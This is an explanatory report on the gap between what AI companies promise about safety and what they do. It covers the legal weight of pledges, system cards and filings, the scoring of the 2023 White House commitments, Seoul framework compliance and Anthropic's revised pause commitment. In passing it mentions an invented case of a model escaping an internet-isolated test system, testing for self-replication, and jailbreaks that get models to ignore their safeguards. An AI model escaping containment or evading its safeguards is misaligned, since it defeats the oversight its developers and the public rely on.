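# Stated and actual deployment intent in AI companies' legal and policy filings

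## Where AI companies state their intentions and what legal weight each statement carries

AI companies regularly tell outsiders what their models are for and how they keep them safe. They make promises to governments, publish rules for testing, set terms for customers, lobby over bills, answer lawsuits and, if they sell shares to the public, describe their business to investors. A company's stated intent is what it says on these subjects in a document with a date and an audience. Its revealed intent is what an observer can infer about its purposes from its releases, contracts, product changes and internal practice.

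When a company's stated and actual deployment intent differ, the legal consequences depend heavily on where it made the statement. An inaccurate sentence about safety testing may have no consequences in a pledge to the White House but serious ones in a share prospectus. The relevant law is mostly American, because most of the companies in dispute are headquartered in the United States, many of them in California.

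### The documents and their readers

A voluntary commitment is a promise to a government or the public that no law requires and that carries no penalty if broken. Its main readers are officials and journalists. Seven AI companies made a set of these promises at the White House in July 2023. The announcement contained no terms on enforcement or compliance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary commitment, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no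 means of enforcing it.

Nobody can sue merely because a company broke a pledge of this kind. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may be able to act, because it can treat a false public promise as deception. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised that possibility in 2023, and another firm, Kelley Drye, argued it outright in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*. Zweifel-Keegan's October 2026 opinion column, *A view from DC*, takes the same view of the newer commitment. These are lawyers' readings of the statute, not court rulings.

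A safety framework is a company's published rules for which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. A system card is the report a company publishes with a particular model, describing its tests and its technical or organisational safeguards against harm. Researchers, business customers and regulators read both; ordinary users seldom do. A false system card is easier to prove because it mostly describes what the company has already done, whereas a framework mostly describes plans that the company can usually rewrite. General consumer and securities law applies to both, and since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has added penalties for the largest developers.

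A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models. It binds the customer more than the company, which can suspend an account but does not promise in the policy that forbidden uses will never happen. A contract binds both sides, so the customer can claim damages if the company fails to supply what it agreed to. Outsiders generally cannot claim damages, and often they cannot read the contract. When the customer is the US government, a supplier that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can also owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act.

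A regulatory comment is a written submission to a government body that is considering a rule or policy. Agencies normally publish the comments they receive, so rivals and journalists read them too. Lying in a comment to a federal agency can be a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, which prohibits knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was untrue, so a bad forecast or a later change of mind is not an offence. The statute does not apply to submissions to state legislatures. In Congress, it applies to administrative filings and committee investigations, but generally not to ordinary lobbying on a bill.

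Lobbying has broad protection from civil suits. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965, a company does not break antitrust law by asking the government to act, even if it hopes to hurt its competitors. In the 1961 case, railroads had run a publicity campaign against truckers and hidden their role in it, and the Court still found no violation. Courts have since extended the doctrine to other civil claims. It does not protect a sham, where a company uses the process itself to harm a competitor and does not care about the outcome, for instance by filing a string of baseless objections to a rival's licence. An AI company can therefore call for regulation in public and oppose a particular bill in private, and the lobbying will rarely give anyone grounds to sue.

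Pleadings and sworn declarations carry different legal weight in court. A pleading is a party's formal statement of its claims or defences. Judges read it as advocacy, but the lawyer who signs one in federal court certifies that its factual contentions have evidence behind them or are likely to after investigation. The court can impose sanctions if the certification is false. Section 1001 exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge. A sworn declaration is a named person's account of facts, and knowingly lying in it is perjury.

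Under the rule of judicial estoppel, a judge may also stop a company that won a case by arguing one thing from arguing the opposite in a later case. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the US Supreme Court listed the main considerations: whether the positions clearly conflict, whether the party persuaded the earlier court, and whether it would gain an unfair advantage from the switch. A company that won one case by describing its chatbot as a mere tool might be barred from arguing in another that the chatbot's output is the company's own speech. The rule is discretionary, and it is unlikely to apply to a company that lost the first argument or made it only in a blog post.

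A company faces the heaviest liability for its registration statement, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material untruth or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is liable even for an innocent error, but directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. An honest opinion that turns out wrong usually does not create liability unless the company withheld facts that undercut it.

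Prospectuses sound gloomier than product launches. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that autonomous abilities "could increase the potential for harm". Such warnings give the company some legal protection, but courts have allowed suits over warnings that presented a risk as merely possible when it had already happened.

### The federal test for deception

For the documents at the weaker end of the range, much depends on general consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The FTC (1983) explained what it counts as deceptive in a policy statement addressed to Congress, and its three-part test remains the standard one:

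- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- The agency judges it from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company aimed its message at a particular group, such as doctors or children, the measure is a reasonable member of that group.
- It must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does.

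The agency does not have to show that the company lied or that the message misled anyone. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. Accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because the agency considers "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. On its face, the 1983 statement suits safety claims about AI rather well.

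The main limit is puffery, the legal term for exaggerated sales talk that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. "Our most thoughtful model yet" is probably puffery, while "We test every model for this ability before release" is a factual claim because someone can check it. The distinction depends on context. The FTC has described a case in which a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The agency rejected the defence because the phrase lent weight to other, grossly exaggerated claims. Sellers can also be liable for stating an opinion they do not honestly hold or for misstating the basis for it.

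Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that section 5 clearly covers express, falsifiable claims about AI products and lists recent enforcement cases: DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. All four concerned what a product could do. DoNotPay, for example, had sold its service as a "robot lawyer". Applying section 5 to a developer's promise about how it would govern its own research would go significantly beyond these cases.

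The FTC's recent positions are mixed on whether it would take that step. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the theory that secretly steering a model away from a correct answer can deceive users, because AI companies have for years marketed their products, explicitly and implicitly, as giving the best answer they can. That is a generous reading of the marketing language. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, reviewed the major providers' actual representations and doubted that they would support a case.

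Yet later in 2026 the FTC argued for a much narrower reading of deception. The District of Columbia had sued four oil companies over their advertising, and the FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* supported the companies. The agency classed advertisements about corporate reputation and sustainability as puffery. It also argued that a court should judge the particular statements a consumer saw together, rather than add up years of corporate messaging, and that a pure omission, with no misleading statement attached, is not deceptive. An AI company accused of trading on a general reputation for caution could use all of these arguments. An amicus brief does not bind courts, but it does indicate which cases the agency is likely to bring.

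Private citizens cannot sue under section 5, so they depend on the FTC, whose willingness to bring cases changes with its leadership. Zweifel-Keegan recounts that Andrew Ferguson dissented in 2024 from an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and that the agency cancelled the order after he became chair. Zweifel-Keegan also cites press reports that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator METR by September 2026. A company that breaks section 5 for the first time usually receives an order to stop, and faces large penalties only if it breaks that order.

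### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, is broader, and more people can enforce it. It covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and each of these is a separate ground for a claim. The California Supreme Court explained how these grounds work in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002).

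The "unlawful" branch makes a violation of another statute unfair competition as well, and a private plaintiff can sometimes use it even where that statute gives private people no right to sue. The "unfair" branch can cover conduct that no other law specifically forbids, though California courts still disagree about how to define "unfair" in consumer cases. Under the "fraudulent" branch, a plaintiff must show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, which is much easier to establish than ordinary fraud. Even a literally true statement can violate this branch if it tends to mislead. Federal courts in California were still quoting that rule in 2025, as the citations collected in Go Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* show.

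Public prosecutors can seek civil penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can generally obtain only an injunction and restitution, which is the return of money the business took through the unfair practice. Until voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the general public. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the practice, so someone who merely read a system card and disliked what the company did next has no claim. The state attorney general can sue without such a loss.

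### Kasky v. Nike

None of this helps if the First Amendment fully protects the statement. A state can ban false commercial speech outright but has to tolerate a good deal of error in public debate. A press release about a company's own ethics can resemble both, and Nike's case depended on whether its statements counted as commercial speech.

In 1996 and 1997 news organisations and campaigners alleged that workers in the Asian factories making Nike's shoes earned less than the legal minimum, worked illegal overtime and suffered abuse. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said the workers were protected from abuse, earned double the local minimum wage on average, and received free meals and health care. It also bought full-page advertisements for a report by Andrew Young, a former ambassador, who had found no evidence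 of illegal or unsafe conditions. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law, alleging that Nike's statements were false.

The trial court dismissed the case on free speech grounds at Nike's request, before hearing any evidence, and the Court of Appeal agreed. According to *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, the Court of Appeal reasoned that a publicity campaign about a company's image called for a different analysis from product advertising. The California Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. The majority wrote that, when applying laws against commercial deception, a court should consider the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message.

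Nike was plainly a commercial speaker. Its audience was commercial too, because university athletic departments buy a lot of shoes and the press releases, though open to everyone, were also aimed at customers. Nike's director of communications had written to one newspaper urging people to remember the company's factory record "during the shopping season". The definition of audience also includes reporters and reviewers likely to pass the message on to buyers. The content consisted of factual statements about the company's own operations, and the majority saw no reason to limit commercial speech to a product's price or quality, since how a company makes its product also influences buyers.

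The majority reasoned mainly that a company can check facts about its own business more easily than anyone else can, and that the risk of a lawsuit is unlikely to silence it because it speaks in order to sell. Nike objected that it was taking part in a public controversy. The majority answered that commercial speech often concerns public controversies, and that a company cannot shield false statements of fact by mixing them with opinion. Nike's views on globalisation, or on the standards companies should observe abroad, remained fully protected.

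Justice Chin made the best case against the ruling in his dissent. He thought it handicapped one side of an important debate, because Nike risked a lawsuit for any factual error in its reply, while its critics could make mistakes with little fear of liability. The same concern applies to AI companies, which may publish less if they fear lawsuits over their safety reports. The majority answered that sellers will keep speaking because they want to sell, which is more convincing for advertisements than for a technical appendix that a company isn't required to write.

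The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without resolving the question. Nike then settled, so no court ever decided whether its statements were false.

Under the three-part test, a system card released with a commercial model looks like commercial speech, because a seller is describing its own testing to business customers and the press. An essay on whether governments should slow AI development doesn't. A pledge to the White House is harder to classify because its first audience is lawmakers. The majority held that an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers stays commercial even if the company also hopes to influence lawmakers, but it didn't decide what happens when one of the three elements is only partly present. Many pledges also concern the future, whereas the test covers representations of fact. California law does treat a promise as deceit if the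 person making it had no intention of keeping it, but this requires proof of what the company intended.

### What conduct proves about intent

A company's later conduct is the obvious evidence of whether it meant a commitment when it made it, but that evidence is imperfect. The policy team that wrote the commitment may have meant it while the product team had never read it. Intentions also change, so a broken promise shows what the company wanted when it broke the promise, and much less about what it wanted when it made it, perhaps two years earlier and with fewer competitors. Outsiders can mistake accidents for choices. They also see only some of the conduct, usually what a journalist, a former employee or a court order has revealed, so a company can appear less honest than others because more of its conduct has leaked.

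Internal records are better evidence because they have dates and show who knew what. Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson, the FTC chair, as saying that "audit trails tell the real story". Much of the law does not require a finding of intent. The FTC's deception test, the fraudulent branch of the Unfair Competition Law and section 11 all depend on what the statement conveyed and whether it was accurate. Perjury, section 1001 and insincere promise cases do require proof of a state of mind, which makes them hard to win.

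### Five ways words and conduct come apart

There are at least five kinds of mismatch between AI companies' stated and actual deployment intent, and they require different evidence. Critics tend to call all of them broken promises. The examples are invented.

- A promise broken. A company pledges to give outside testers thirty days with each new model, then releases one that no tester has seen. The evidence is simple here, and the difficulty lies in finding anyone with the power to enforce the pledge.
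- Wording that allows two readings. A company promises safeguards before it "deploys" a model, and lets its own staff use the model for months without them because it takes the word to mean release to customers. Under the FTC's test the company answers for a false reading if reasonable consumers would adopt it. A regulator or a rival may have to argue over definitions instead.
- A promise withdrawn or replaced. A company's safety framework says in March that it will halt training if it cannot secure a model; the October version omits the line, and training continues. If the company announced the change, it may have deceived nobody, though people who relied on the March version have a fair complaint. If it went on citing the old promise, the case is much stronger.
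- A true statement narrower than it sounds. A company says that it never trains on business customers' data, and trains on everyone else's. The 2023 White House commitments had a limit of this sort in their text: where they mentioned particular models, Davis Wright Tremaine noted, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. Whether such a statement misleads depends on how prominently the company displays the limit.
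- A failure of control that nobody intended. A company says that its test systems have no connection to the internet, and a configuration error gives one model a way out. There was no bad faith, but the statement was still false, and under a test that ignores intent the company can be liable for it. It cannot easily shift the blame to the model, either. Ferguson, as Zweifel-Keegan reports, regards an AI agent as a tool and holds the company that set it to work responsible for the result.

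## The 2023 White House commitments and how companies scored on them

The 2023 White House commitments were the first major safety promises that leading AI companies made to a government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple signed in July 2024. Because the commitments carry no penalties, researchers and campaigners have provided the main check on them by comparing the promises with what the companies say they have done.

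### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments:

1. Test models by trying to make them misbehave, which the industry calls red-teaming, using both staff and outside experts. The tests should cover weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks such as bias.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
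3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders. A thief who copies the weights can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
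8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about the technology.

Some of the commitments are specific enough for an auditor to check, such as limiting access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. In others, the companies "commit generally to" empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, which almost any large company could claim to have done. The document does not specify how much testing is enough or who decides.

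The commitments' vague wording lets weak measures count as compliance. A year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made this point in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* about bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. He said even a bounty that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies". The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

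### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In the most detailed review, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They split the commitment on societal risks, for example, into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

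The researchers scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, giving 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers used only material they had gathered by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. Two researchers scored each indicator separately for each company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

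Model weight security, for example, was scored on three indicators. OpenAI earned a point for protecting the weights because it had described secure research environments built for that purpose. It earned another for restricting access because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. The researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, so OpenAI got two points out of three, or 67%. Anthropic also scored 67%, but it earned the insider threat point because it had disclosed an insider risk programme, and missed the access point because its description of access controls did not specifically mention weights.

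Overall, OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The average in the published version by Wang and colleagues was 53.3%. The scores for each commitment varied widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
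| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Societal risk research | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Outside reporting of weaknesses | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23% | 10 |

The paper's official abstract gives slightly different figures, with an overall average of 52% and an average of 17% for model weight security, where 11 companies scored zero. The difference on weight security comes from Palantir's score. In the detailed scores, the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Changing its score to zero produces the abstract's figures for weight security. On either count, most signatories had published nothing that met the researchers' criteria on protecting their weights.

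The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership itself earned points for information sharing, which accounts for part of their lead. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

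### Problems with scoring from public evidence

A company can score zero on something it does. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Model weight security is the hardest case, since a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence, and that only the commitment on public reporting required publication. However, in the original text the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures.

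The researchers still think it fair to judge companies by what they publish, because the commitments were prominent public promises, the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and one of the commitments' three stated aims was to earn public trust. Companies also control their own scores, because they choose what to disclose. On weight security, at least one company met each indicator, which suggests that others could reveal more without making theft easier. These are good reasons to expect disclosure, but the scores still measure how well companies documented their compliance, so a low score is weak evidence that a company did nothing.

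High scores can overstate how well a company behaves, because a company can publish a policy and not follow it. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned its point on protecting children by partnering with two child safety organisations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

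OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, largely because of its own report on o1. Transformer cites a Washington Post article alleging that OpenAI rushed internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The study's rules did not allow such an account to affect the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' published safety frameworks, has the same limitation. It warns that taking promises at face value may overrate companies that follow through poorly, and gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results.

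Default points also raise the average. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and the researchers gave all eight full marks for watermarking. Removing those points and Palantir's three for weight security from both the total and the maximum would lower the overall average from 53.3% to about 50%.

Many of the answers required judgement, and the two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Stein-Perlman, who was not on the team, said in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them, citing an OpenAI source from 2023. Neither review found evidence that Microsoft or Meta tested for self-replication. Meta told Transformer that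 it instead tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which it considered a possible precursor.

It is also unclear which models the promises covered. When the September group joined, the White House changed the scope from models more powerful than any then released to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The researchers reasonably scored each company's flagship at the end of 2024, but Microsoft's was Phi-4, a deliberately small model. A company could argue that the promises never covered some of the products the researchers examined.

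Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- Each commitment should have a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Governments should tailor commitments to particular companies or to their role in the industry. It makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't develop models to guard model weights.
- Companies should have to show the public what they did, for instance in a report six months after signing. The report should help to establish whether they changed anything because of the commitment.

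The scores don't show whether a company adopted a practice because of the commitments. A company that already ran a bug bounty in 2023 earned the same point as one that started a bounty to keep its promise.

### What companies answered when asked

Another approach is to ask the companies directly, as the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, did for a separate set of promises. In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference with eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content in elections, including one to be transparent with the public.

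The companies had three chances to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an invitation to send updates to the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85% gave Warner some information, fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66% of the commitments.

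The answers also varied in quality. Google told Warner about specific measures, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what they had done. The Brennan Center could not audit the companies' claims because the accord gave outsiders no right to do so and set no common measures of progress. It accepted the claims unchecked and used each company's best answer on each commitment, so its ratings are more likely to be too generous than too harsh.

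The Brennan Center also asked companies about the White House commitments they had signed, although its published review covered only the election accord. It suggested that companies respond to each numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon twelve days after the deadline with a general statement. The statement covered red-teaming, bug reporting and watermarks in some detail, but the security measures it described mostly protected customers' data, and it did not mention insider threats or the protection of unreleased weights.

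Google addressed the commitments one by one in a reply that the Brennan Center published alongside Schrantz's. On model weights, it said it stored its models within its own infrastructure, where it "can apply" its security framework. It described no programme for detecting insider threats. As evidence that it was sharing information about risks, Google cited its signature on another voluntary pledge, the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

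### After the change of administration

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop contacted all 16 signatories for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* and asked whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration, as it had with the old one, and pointed to posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulating Trump. Amazon, IBM and Salesforce gave general statements about responsible AI. The article includes no answer from the other seven.

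Trump's administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. A company could argue that California's SB 53 now replaces part of the commitments, since their wording does not specify federal regulation, but SB 53 does not cover everything in them.

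Anthropic removed the commitments from its website in early 2025, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour them. The removal complicates a recommendation by Wang and colleagues, who had praised Anthropic's commitments page as a model for other companies because it matched each promise with what the company had done. Anthropic still maintains such a page. In the July 2026 version, the sections on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting link the company's practices to the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct, but not to the White House commitments.

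Nobody appears to have rescored the 16 companies since Wang and colleagues published their paper in October 2025. Their evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it cannot show whether companies kept their promises under a less demanding administration. Later research has mostly addressed other questions. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses the design of voluntary commitments, including those made at the White House, and rates it as failing four of six criteria, partly because companies can revise their promises unilaterally.

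## The 2024 Seoul safety commitments and the groups that track them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are promises that 16 companies made to the British and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They are voluntary, like the White House commitments, but more demanding, because they set a deadline for each company to publish a safety framework and include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Several groups track whether the companies kept these promises, and they reach different verdicts because they count different things as compliance.

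### What the companies promised

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, required each company to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The most important of its eight numbered paragraphs are the first four:

1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
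2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The other four cover continued investment in safety, internal accountability, public transparency and the role of outsiders in checking the company's work.

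The promise not to deploy is weaker than it first appears because each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". The preamble also lets companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they publish their reasons. Since the promise is in paragraph IV, a company could arguably drop it and still comply by explaining why. A government could answer that a clause about changing methods was not meant to cancel the central promise. No court or regulator is responsible for settling such a dispute.

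The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A smaller signatory could argue that it has no such model, even though it promised to publish a framework.

When the commitments came out, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

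### Who met the deadline

Nine of the 16 companies had a framework in place by the Paris summit. METR, the AI safety evaluator, keeps a list of the documents. Combining the publication dates with the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives this result for the original signatories:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI published on time.
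- xAI published a draft on time and the final version about six months late.
- IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately from the frameworks for severe risks.
- Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing that METR counted.

Some companies had little to do to meet the deadline. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and OpenAI had published one that December. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect on them.

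Four more companies signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added new names on 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* puts the total at 20. METR lists frameworks from two of the four, Magic and Nvidia, but none from 01.AI or Minimax.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of deployment

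On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card (Google's term for a system card). Within days anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card once the model became generally available. General availability came in June, so by that standard Google published the card early. But the model was already in a free public app, which an ordinary user would consider a release.

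In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to identify the government agencies and independent groups that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

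The Seoul text supports the parliamentarians less clearly than their letter implied. It requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done. It also requires them to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but sets no date for doing so. The parliamentarians have a stronger case based on the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report published weeks after release cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime. Google could also repeat the delay with every new model by calling each first release experimental.

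### xAI's late framework

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 was eight pages long and applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. It did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, which is the subject of the third Seoul paragraph. xAI wrote that it would publish a revised version within three months.

xAI missed that deadline, 10 May, without publishing a new version or a public explanation. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's removal of the White House commitments, pointed out the lapse a few days later. xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July and did not publish the final framework until August.

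This case is simpler than Google's because xAI wrote both the promise and the date itself. A draft might count as publishing a framework by the Paris summit, but xAI still missed its own deadline. The only consequence was bad publicity, which did not stop xAI from releasing a major model before it had finished the framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found no procedure in xAI's final framework connecting a breach of the framework's thresholds to a decision about deployment. The institute's report card, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". If that is right, xAI has published the document it promised at Seoul without the process that paragraph IV required.

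### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first of its kind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the original version ranked safeguards in AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with narrower ones.

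The old wording comes from a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* and from the later policy's change log. The new wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first published as version 3.0 and revised four times by July.

| Version | Wording on pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The levels system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind |
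| 2.0, October 2024 | Maintains a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on its competitors; it "cannot commit" to its wider safety recommendations unilaterally |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too |

Anthropic will now delay a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one as capable. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. In both cases the commitment covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

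These conditions leave out the case that worries safety researchers most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The old policy required Anthropic to pause even in that case. Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing. The definition of a highly capable model determines when the remaining commitments apply. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second test requires an actual acceleration, so constant overall progress would not meet it, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

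Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the careless developers set the pace and the responsible one loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

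This argument was already available when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, since it had competitors then too. A promise to pause is also most useful when it is hard to keep, and competition is the main reason it would be hard. The argument still has some merit, because a pause by one company might reduce risk very little if three others were about to release similar models.

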